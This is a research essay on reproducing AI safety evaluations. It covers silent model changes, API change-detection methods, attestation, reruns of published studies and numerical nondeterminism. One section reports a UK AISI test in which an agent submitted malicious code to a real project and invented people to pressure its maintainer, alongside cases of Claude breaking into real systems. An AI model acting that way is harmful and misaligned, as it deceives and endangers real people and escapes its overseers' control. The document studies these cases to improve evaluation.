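A model's behaviour can change under a fixed name, although the fingerprint survey can't show this. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model was labelled GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

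This is a clear case of a model's behaviour changing while its name stayed the same, but the name was a general one in a consumer product, so the case is not evidence that the dated snapshots changed. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. That seems too strong for an evaluation that used a dated snapshot through the API, though an evaluator who typed questions into ChatGPT could not have assumed that earlier results still applied.

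A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is often cited as proof that models drift, although it compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI openly distinguished. It found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. When they also tested composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Testing only primes had made a change in the default guess look like the loss of an ability. A revised version of the study used both kinds of number and still found a fall, from 84% to 51%, so the changed guess explains much of the original result but perhaps not all of it.

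Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, also note that the versions were explicitly different. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether the model behind a dated name stays fixed. It does show a weakness in refusal tests that use only harmful requests. On such a test, a model that has become better at recognising harm will score the same as a model that refuses more of everything. An evaluator needs some harmless requests too in order to interpret a change.

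Behaviour can also change because of a fault in the service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who used the right model name during that time could still have collected some answers from a malfunctioning service, and the provider couldn't have warned them because it hadn't noticed the problem.

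### What the providers promise

OpenAI has said for years that it doesn't quietly change models in its API. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted its position as "The models are static there", and noted that OpenAI was referring to the API and had not mentioned ChatGPT. Two years later, when OpenAI cut the price of o3, some customers suspected that it had substituted a compressed version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, replied that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name, with the explicit exception of chatgpt-4o-latest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

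OpenAI goes further in one respect in its current documentation. On its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, it writes that snapshots let users lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Sanders's assurance and Anthropic's guarantee for its pinned model IDs both concern the underlying model. Consistent behaviour is a larger promise, because a new filter or hidden instruction could change behaviour even if the weights stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't specify on the page whether the promise covers filters.

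The same page lists only one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, and its name has no date. The name refers to a snapshot for now, but it could become an alias, as gpt-4o is, if OpenAI later adds a dated version of GPT-6 Astra. A paper that reports "gpt-6-astra" would then be ambiguous. OpenAI still lists dated names for older models in its API reference, including gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and two GPT-4o snapshots.

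Names can also be ambiguous from the start. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and cost. A paper that reports only "GPT-5.6" might be referring to any of them, although that alias points to Sol.

Later readers also need to know when an alias began pointing to a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had begun pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed aliases and the snapshots they pointed to, but didn't say when the change happened. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the dated name or by saving the provider's model page on the day of the test.

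When a company other than the developer hosts a model, even a precise version name may reach a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a user who didn't read the changelog and kept requesting the old name would have received answers from the new model without any sign of the change.

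### What outsiders can detect

Since names and fingerprints are weak evidence, outsiders have tried to detect changes in a model from its answers. The most sensitive of these methods uses log-probabilities. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token, because a model may keep choosing the same token while that token's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

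Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this at two points in time and average the log-probability of each token in each set. The averaging is necessary because identical requests return slightly different values, depending on the hardware and on other users' requests. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

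Here *n* is the number of different tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later sets. To test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the samples between the two sets and count how often the shuffled data give a value of *S* at least as large as the original.

They tested the method on 290 versions of five small open-weight models, each altered in a known way. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, meaning one small adjustment of the weights on one example. A light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less was much harder to detect. Over all the alterations, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost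 $332 with the algebra test and 14 cents with the method.

The main obstacle to this method is access to log-probabilities. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and each model served by one provider is an endpoint. Of the 710 endpoints that could be reached, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

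Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes therefore remain mostly unconfirmed.

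Monitoring of 19 OpenAI endpoints detected no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. One of them, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, was monitored from June to December 2025 and returned 129 fingerprints in the survey the following spring. The periods don't overlap, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, the lack of detected changes makes it less likely that OpenAI was repeatedly altering the weights of its snapshots. Small changes could have gone undetected because the alarm threshold for live endpoints was deliberately high.

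Checking the log-probabilities after the letter "x" can also miss changes that matter for safety tests. A provider could make a classifier that blocks harmful requests much stricter without changing those log-probabilities, because the classifier would not block "x". An evaluator who studies refusals should therefore also resend some of the harmful requests from the test itself, especially ones that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

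The token-based test that Chauvin and colleagues published in February 2026 works without log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a model should always output its most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token on every request. But for a few prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the first token varies between requests. A tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, and the model then outputs only one of the two tokens.

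The paper also explains why ties are so useful. For a small change in the weights, the strength of the signal available to any test is

SNR² = (1/τ²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh*

where τ is the temperature, *h* the direction of the change, *J* the sensitivity of the model's token scores to its weights, and Σ the spread of the randomly drawn tokens. If one token is ahead, Σ shrinks to zero faster than τ² as the temperature falls, and the signal disappears. If two tokens are tied, Σ stays about the same while 1/τ² grows without limit. Almost any change then becomes detectable.

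The tester finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these 50 times as a reference and later takes a few more samples to compare. A single prompt isn't enough, because if two answers are equally likely, three new samples will all agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which would look like a change even when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore combine five prompts. In live monitoring, they also counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

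On altered open-weight models, the test scored 0.9, nearly as good as log-probability tracking, and cost about $2.20 a year. On live services, it flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One was the Mistral model, which the changelog confirms Together AI had redirected.

It is less clear how well the test would work on the leading closed models. The endpoints in the live study cost an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer. If the provider hides that reasoning, the tester can't see the first token the model produces, which is why the method failed on two endpoints. Testers can switch reasoning off for some models, but OpenAI lists no such setting for GPT-6 Astra.

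Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show that the provider was serving the advertised model when the monitoring began. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) address this in *API-TAIL*, which tests for providers that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The researchers run the advertised model on their own computers to calculate how surprising each returned answer is. Honest providers also change the typical level of surprise, for example by using a different temperature or a default system prompt. To adjust for this, the test first fits one temperature to the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above what the model would normally produce.

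They collected 143,955 responses in their main study, published in October 2026, and simulated audits of 200 requests each. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the answers were long, the test nearly always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model as served by its own developer. Even with 400 requests, a quarter of them answered by the older release, it raised the alarm only 7% of the time. An older release is also the substitute a provider would be most likely to have available.

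The test needs a trusted copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Even with the weights, the auditor has to know how honest providers run the model. When Mei and colleagues left out a common setting that discourages repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers.

For a closed model, the only reference an outsider can have is a set of earlier answers, which someone has to collect when the safety test is run. An evaluator could sample some border inputs that day and publish the results with the scores. In the live study, this initial stage cost less than half a cent per endpoint, although it would cost more for an expensive model. A later reader could repeat the sampling before rerunning the test. If the results differed, the reader would know that something had changed, but not whether the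 change affected refusals. If they matched, the reader could be more confident that the weights were the same.

A provider that recognised the test prompts could keep the model's answers to them constant while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest private and replacing them over time. If the answers to the private prompts changed and the answers to the public ones didn't, the provider might have adapted to the public ones. This seems worth doing for a regulator's audit but is probably excessive for most research, since ordinary maintenance is a much more likely cause of change than deception.

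*Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin's summary of the two monitoring papers, accepts small changes to models but argues that providers should always disclose them. It also argues that providers should return log-probabilities, at least for models that nobody would gain much by copying.

### What hardware attestation would prove

A provider could also prove which model it is running without publishing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how this might work with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to alter unnoticed. At start-up, the provider commits to specific weights and a serving configuration. The hardware then issues a report that ties a signing key to that configuration, and the service signs each answer with the key. Anyone who has the report can check that a signed answer came from that configuration.

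With such signatures, the reader who got 89% refusals instead of 94% could compare the reports for the March and June answers. If the reports matched and covered everything from the filters to the hidden instructions, the reader could rule out a change in the served configuration and look for the cause in the grader, the sampling or chance. The signatures would not show that the model was safe or that the first group had graded its answers properly.

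It therefore matters what the provider includes in the commitment. If a filter runs on a separate machine outside the sealed environment, the provider could change it and the reports would still match. If the commitment covers every detail of the software and hardware, the reports could change as often as OpenAI's fingerprints do, and a new report would be just as hard to interpret. Attesting the weights, hidden instructions, filters and serving software separately might be sensible, because an auditor could then see when only the serving software had changed.

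Cryptographic proofs could also show, without special hardware, that a computation used a particular model, while revealing nothing else about it. They are still slow to produce. Chauvin and colleagues cite one system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Attestation is faster, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that running it at commercial scale would take suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. It also relies on the provider to set up the sealed environment honestly, and doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Outsiders can't add it to a service because the provider owns the weights, machines and filters.

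## What happened when published studies were rerun

In 2025, Florian Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun a group of studies that had used OpenAI's models, about a year after the studies came out, but did not fully reproduce any of them. The studies were about software engineering, such as whether a model can translate programs from one language to another. The share that can be reproduced may be different for safety evaluations, though safety evaluators can also lose a script or access to a model.

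### From 85 articles to five reruns

Angermeir and colleagues drew their sample from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024, ICSE and ASE. They took all 78 ICSE articles that reported experiments with language models, but only the seven such ASE articles that had a badge for their artefact, the package of code and data released with a paper. The sample is therefore probably a little better documented than the field as a whole.

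Of the 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI's services. Eighteen of those came with an artefact that looked usable, and the team got five to run. They repeated each one up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500 on it, and compared the published figures with the range that held 95% of their own results.

| What the study tested | Reruns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | 15 | Success from Python was 79.9% in the paper and 45.6% to 55.3% in the reruns |
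| Summarising code | 30 | No published figure matched |
| Writing text-search patterns from descriptions | 30 | 5 of 26 figures matched |
| Finding security flaws in code | 30 | About two-thirds of the figures matched |
| Parsing log files | 30 | 25 of 32 figures matched |

They count the last two studies as partly reproduced and the other three as not reproduced. Those three results don't show that the original researchers did poor work. In the translation study, Pan and colleagues had identified the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir's team had to choose a snapshot and used gpt-4-0613. The team also had to build the software environment in which the translated programs run. The gap of more than 20 points could come from either of these or from the original work, and because the record doesn't show how much each contributed, it is, in Guba's terms, variation that nobody can track.

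Siddiq and colleagues stated in their study of search patterns that they had used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their released code didn't specify the version, and the rerun used a later one. The 21 figures that failed to match therefore partly reflect differences between two versions of the model.

A match can be misleading too. In the study of security flaws, the precision for one prompt (the share of flagged code that was actually flawed) ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 reruns. The published figure of 75.2% fell inside that range, but so would almost any plausible result. Under this rule, a noisy measurement is more likely to count as reproduced than a stable one. Some figures in the log-parsing study failed even though they missed by only a percentage point or two.

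The code-summarising study is more concerning because its conclusion changed. Ahmed and colleagues had proposed a way of adding information to prompts. In the reruns, the added information still helped slightly with Java but made results for Python and PHP worse than the plain baseline. The team could rerun only a small part of the study because most of it used code-davinci-002, one of the Codex models that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. For the rest, they again had to guess the model version.

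### Which failures a better record would have prevented

Most of the 85 articles failed for ordinary reasons. Thirty-five came without code or data, and another 15 came with packages too incomplete to repair. Eight didn't identify the model beyond a phrase such as "ChatGPT". Fifty gave their prompts or explained how they had built them, but only 29 reported the temperature and only 14 reported the other sampling settings. The researchers had all of this information when they did the work and could have reported it.

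Even a perfect record of a model can't restore it once it has been withdrawn. Angermeir and colleagues list the obstacles for the 13 promising studies they couldn't run. For ten of them, they list no withdrawn model. Instead, scripts were missing, the code depended on unspecified versions of other software, or the instructions were too thin to follow. The other three studies used withdrawn models, but two of them also had faulty code, and the third relied on another outside service that had been phased out. Better records and more careful code might have made the first ten studies runnable, but probably not the other three.

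Angermeir and colleagues wanted the reruns to be independent, so they didn't contact the original researchers. An auditor in Miller's position would have asked them for the missing scripts. The counts describe what the researchers published, which is what most readers have to work with, and may understate what they kept.

Sixteen of the articles had a badge for a reusable artefact, which is supposed to mean that reviewers found the package complete, working and documented. About a year later, half of those packages failed on at least one of these points. Most packages had apparently not changed since the conferences, so the reviewers may have been lenient, or the software that the packages depend on may have changed. If the software changed, the reviewers could have been right at the time, but a reader who relied on the badge a year later would still have been misled.

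Angermeir and colleagues themselves compare studies of language models with qualitative research and find the same kinds of problems in both. They argue that the problems are less excusable in language model studies, because researchers can recreate the original conditions. That seems right for the missing prompts and scripts, but wrong for the five of the 18 studies whose models are no longer available.

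One of their suggestions is to include an open-weight model in the comparison, which half of the 85 articles didn't do. This would give later readers something fixed to test against, although it wouldn't preserve the closed model. If a reader reruns a refusal test and gets the published rate for the open-weight model but not for the closed one, the requests and the grader are probably working as they did before, and the reader can look for the cause on the provider's side.

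### What saved answers allowed after the models had gone

Angermeir's team made their attempt after about a year. A complete code package can stay in an archive for much longer, but a hosted model may be retired within months. Most of the models in Dipankar Sarkar's self-audit, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, were gone within about ten weeks. Sarkar measured whether models give the same answer when asked repeatedly to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. The host retired three of the fifteen models named in the paper on 16 June and seven more on 15 July. The retired models included the top two in Sarkar's ranking.

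This was not a safety test either, and it used open models on a commercial host. Someone with enough hardware could in principle run many of them again, though in a different serving configuration. That isn't possible with a closed model. Johnson and Obradovich, whom Sarkar cites, reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

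Sarkar still had 293 raw answers. They cover only 20 of the 22 prompts and omit one of the ranked models, because Sarkar added the option to save answers partway through. The ranking had measured only consistency, so Sarkar used the saved answers to check whether consistent answers were also correct. The prompts contained explicitly marked rules, which Sarkar could compare with the answers without querying any model. Roughly one in five of the items that a model presented as copied from the prompt matched nothing marked there. The larger of two Mistral models ranked above the smaller for consistency but was less accurate.

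The saved answers also exposed a mistake in the analysis. Sarkar wanted to know how many repetitions a result needs before it settles. The documentation described the tolerance for settling as relative to the average, but the program treated it as an absolute number. With a relative tolerance, 80 of 98 combinations of model and prompt settled before the last repetition, but only 50 did with an absolute one. No one, including Sarkar, could have worked out the second figure from a summary table alone.

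Another problem was that Sarkar had measured some combinations more than once and hadn't recorded the rule for choosing which measurement to use. One reasonable rule gives perfect consistency in 28% of combinations, and another, which Sarkar had used, gives 20.5%. Lincoln and Guba wanted choices like this recorded in a dated log. Here the choice moved the headline result by about seven percentage points without any change in the models' answers.

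Of the seven claims and assumptions Sarkar examined, only the identification of the least consistent model remained strongly supported. Sarkar withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were structurally inaccessible. That claim was based on repeated failed requests. More likely, Sarkar's own program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged every slow answer as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering can easily take longer than that.

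To test how easily a setting can produce such failures, Sarkar sent a simpler task to 11 models that the host still served. Eight failed when their output was limited to 1,500 tokens and succeeded when the limit was 8,000. One of the eight took 78 seconds, so the original program would have discarded its answer anyway. The cause of the original failures remains unresolved, because the original program set no limit on output length and the models in question were no longer available. But the archive contained five successful answers from a Zhipu model, enough to refute the claim that Zhipu's models could not be reached.

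Safety evaluators could make the same mistake, perhaps with worse consequences. If a request times out and the program stores an empty answer, a grader may count it as a refusal, making a slow model look cautious. Sarkar had plenty of saved answers but too little information about the requests that produced none. Failed requests therefore belong in the archive too, with the error message, the time each one took and the limits in force.

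### A saved run resumed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agents had live internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

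Nobody could responsibly repeat that test unchanged, because it would mean giving the agent open internet access again, and the maintainer now knows what happened. But the institute had the transcript. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces an investigation into why the agent acted as it did, and the technical report contains the procedure.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run partway through. Long agent runs outgrow the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary written by the model. The investigators produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another program, without internet access, made up the results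 of the model's commands, drawing on the original transcripts where it could.

To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, they added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model and 2,250 over ten models. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. They couldn't have learned this from the transcript alone, since it contains only what the model did with the information it had.

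The replays used the same summarising process as the original, and the cyber classifiers were off in both. But even the replays without clarifications started from a slightly different point. Mythos 5 had described real people as "personas" in its own summary, and the investigators replaced such wording with neutral terms throughout. The commands were also simulated, and a model may behave differently if it notices that the results are invented. In 9% of its replays, Mythos 5 considered that they might be. GPT-6 Astra was aware of the simulation so often that the investigators left it out of this part of their main analysis.

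Järviniemi and colleagues identify the models by names such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but give no dated versions, so a reader has to assume that the Mythos 5 in the replays was the same as the one in July.

Because of these differences, the replays are better evidence about the effect of the clarifications than about how often the incident would recur. All the replays for a model use the same edited wording and the same kind of simulator, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 original runs, which is a better estimate of the frequency under the original conditions, though it comes from one exercise with an unusual setup.

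### Who can read a saved transcript

A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately analyses the nine runs. The two teams discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who code the same interviews independently. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an outside review. Everyone else has the published summary, which marks every edit and replaces the sensitive parts. Readers can use it to judge whether a clarification was clear, but it doesn't contain enough detail for them to relabel the original run.

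Even a full transcript may contain text that the tested model didn't write. Some services replace a model's reasoning with a summary, apparently written by a second model. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran replays with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. They think the summarising model was refusing to write the summary. A grader searching the transcripts could mistake these for refusals by Mythos 5. The researchers avoided this problem by analysing the full reasoning, which ordinary customers generally can't get.

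Old transcripts can also answer questions that arose after they were saved. After the July incident, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had a comparable problem with an evaluation partner whose supposedly sealed tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed one set of transcripts and found a fourth case there.

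That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A rerun with the released model might never have revealed it. The case also offers a little support for Miller's observation that people keep better track of their records when an outsider will read them.

### What each kind of record permits

The fullest record of the research group's test with 500 harmful requests would contain the requests, settings, grader, code and saved answers. While the provider still serves the same model, a reader can use this record to rerun the test and collect new answers. The reader can also check whether changing something, such as the system prompt, affects the refusal rate.

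Once the model is no longer available, the reader can still regrade the saved answers or use them to study a new question, such as whether the model refused more often when a request mentioned a weapon. But the reader can't send the model new requests. If the group saved only one answer to each request, the reader also can't find out how often the model would have answered differently on a second try.

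If the model is still available, an investigator can resume a saved conversation with an agent at a chosen point with altered information, as UK AISI did. If the model has been replaced, the investigator can give the same history to its successor, but the results will be about the successor rather than the original model.

If the group published only its method and the 94% figure, readers can judge whether the method sounds sensible but can't find answers that the grader mislabelled.

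## How much a safety score moves when the model stays the same

A reader can rerun a safety test on a model whose weights are on her own computer and still get a different score. Nobody can replace that model or add a filter without her knowledge, so experiments on open-weight models show how much a score varies when the model stays the same. Evaluators of closed models would normally face the same kind of variation even if the provider kept a dated snapshot fixed.

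### The same four models, tested twice

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, looked for ways to make a small open-weight model, VibeThinker-3B, less likely to help with harmful requests. They compared four checkpoints (saved sets of weights): the original and three retrained versions. The first retrained version, ES, came from a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. The second, ESPG, came from the researchers' own method, which also pulls the weights back towards the original. The third, GRPO, came from a common form of reinforcement learning.

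The first run sent the same 200 harmful requests to each checkpoint and collected one response per request at temperature zero. A grader model labelled each complete response as safe or unsafe. A second run repeated both steps with the same files and the same recorded settings. A later, larger test collected eight responses per request.

| Version | Unsafe of 200, first run | Unsafe of 200, second run | Unsafe rate, eight responses per request |
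|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 20 | 15.4% |
| ES | 25 | 25 | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 11 | 18 | 9.9% |
| GRPO | 20 | 11 | 15.2% |

The first run alone would suggest that GRPO made the model less safe, while the second would suggest that it nearly halved the number of unsafe responses and produced the safest of the four versions. In the larger test, GRPO had no detectable effect. It differed from the original by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points better to 1.6 points worse. Only ESPG was clearly safer than the original, by 5.5 points. The larger test used a temperature of 0.6, which also made the models complete more of their answers, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

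At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs, although the responses typically matched for their first 390 to 522 characters. A change in the system prompt would probably have altered them from the start, and Latif and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding. When asked for words to irritate an unemployed spouse, the original model gave a response that counted as unsafe in one run and safe in the other.

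Shorter answers have less room to diverge. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated refusal tests on open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The temperature was again zero. On repetition, 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of all answers switched between refused and not refused. Most of the answers that changed therefore kept their verdict, since a model can refuse in many different words.

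The flips nearly cancelled out. If only rounding differs between two runs, a borderline request is as likely to go from refused to answered as from answered to refused. If 4.3% of verdicts flip in a test with 500 requests, about 21 verdicts change, but the total number of refusals would typically move by only √21, or four to five, which is just under one percentage point. A fall from 470 refusals to 445 would be far too large for such flips to explain. But a model that reasons at length or draws its answers at random could have a higher flip rate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that flips may not cancel under other conditions. Even in their own tests, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved by one to six points over four to eight repeats per model.

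Some of the flips may also have come from the grader, an OpenAI model accessed through the API. In another check, it judged unchanged answers again, and the new verdicts differed from the recorded ones by zero to four percentage points, depending on the condition.

### How rounding changes an answer

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero, expecting the same answer every time. This removes random sampling, but small differences in the model's arithmetic remain.

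Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, rounds the result to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A language model does many additions to calculate a score for each possible next token. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that fast serving software chooses the order of the additions based on the shape of the calculation, which depends on the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on which other requests are in its batch.

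This usually has no effect, because one token scores far higher than the rest. But if two tokens are almost tied, as with Chauvin's border inputs, a difference in the last digit can decide which one ranks first. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a model has to continue "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". It picks "eggs" with one set of rounding errors and "butter" with another. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the recipe may differ too. In a refusal test, a near-tie early in the answer could decide whether the model apologises or starts to help.

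An evaluator who sends requests to a commercial service can't control the batch, because other customers' requests fill it. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that answers vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". Two identical requests sent a minute apart may end up in batches of different sizes.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect in a small controlled test of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The test ran one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 that included other prompts. Four of the five outputs were identical, and the output from the batch of 8 first differed from them at token 58. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an answer but not how often this happens.

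Yuan and colleagues varied more conditions in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), comparing 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, all at temperature zero. Models that reason at length varied more than others, partly because their two most likely tokens were often very close in probability. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites this work for the finding that one reasoning model's accuracy could shift by up to 9%. When Yuan and colleagues stored the numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16, the variation almost disappeared.

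Engineers can also write software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, or that recomputes each token as a check. *MarginGate* (2026) describes several such systems and criticizes them for doing the extra work at every step, although only near-ties need it. Such software can be much slower, and *Vega-Fafnir* cites a loss of up to 63% in the speed of matrix multiplications. Someone with open weights can accept the slower speed for a test. With a closed model, the provider would have to run such software, and an outside evaluator can only measure the variation, by sending each prompt more than once.

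### How many answers to collect per prompt

The value of repeated answers depends on where the variation comes from. Some prompts are harder for a model to refuse than others, and the model may also respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions. If an evaluator sends *N* prompts and collects *K* answers to each, the standard error of the average score (roughly, how far it typically falls from the true value) is

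SE = √(*B*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*))

*B* is the variance between prompts in the model's probability of refusing. *W* is the average variance within a prompt. A prompt that the model refuses with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the model always or never refuses it and 0.25 if it refuses half the time. *W* covers both random sampling and rounding, since the evaluator can see that the answers differ but not why. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, and Latif and colleagues use the same split. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

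Suppose a test has 200 prompts, with *B* = 0.03 and *W* = 0.02. These are invented values, but a real test would come close to them if the model always refused 181 of the prompts, always answered three, and refused the other 16 half the time. The refusal rate would then be about 94.5%. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| What the score should describe | One answer per prompt | Eight answers per prompt |
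|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour on prompts of this kind | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Its behaviour on these 200 prompts only | 1.0 | 0.35 |

In the lower row, the *B* term drops out because the prompts stay the same. The only uncertainty comes from the 16 prompts that the model refuses on some runs but not others. The number of refusals among them varies by about two from run to run, and two out of 200 is one percentage point. With eight answers to each prompt, most of this variation averages out. The upper row also includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because another 200 might have contained more or fewer difficult ones. Asking the same 200 again can't reduce that uncertainty, so even with unlimited answers the standard error would still be 1.2 points.

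*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, evaluators often publish a single figure without specifying which of the two they mean. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy.

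The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The Wilson intervals calculated earlier for the two runs of 500 requests, with 94% and 89% refusals, are also needlessly wide because they treat the requests as a sample from a larger pool, although the reader sent the same ones both times.

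To find out whether a model has changed, an evaluator should rerun the same prompts and compare the two scores, so the lower row of the table is the relevant one. The standard error of the difference between two equally noisy runs is √2 times that of one run, or 1.4 points with one answer per prompt and 0.5 with eight. A two-point fall could easily be chance with one answer per prompt, but with eight it would be four standard errors, and the reader should look for a change in the model, the settings or the grader. This seems a good reason to collect several answers per prompt when a test first runs.

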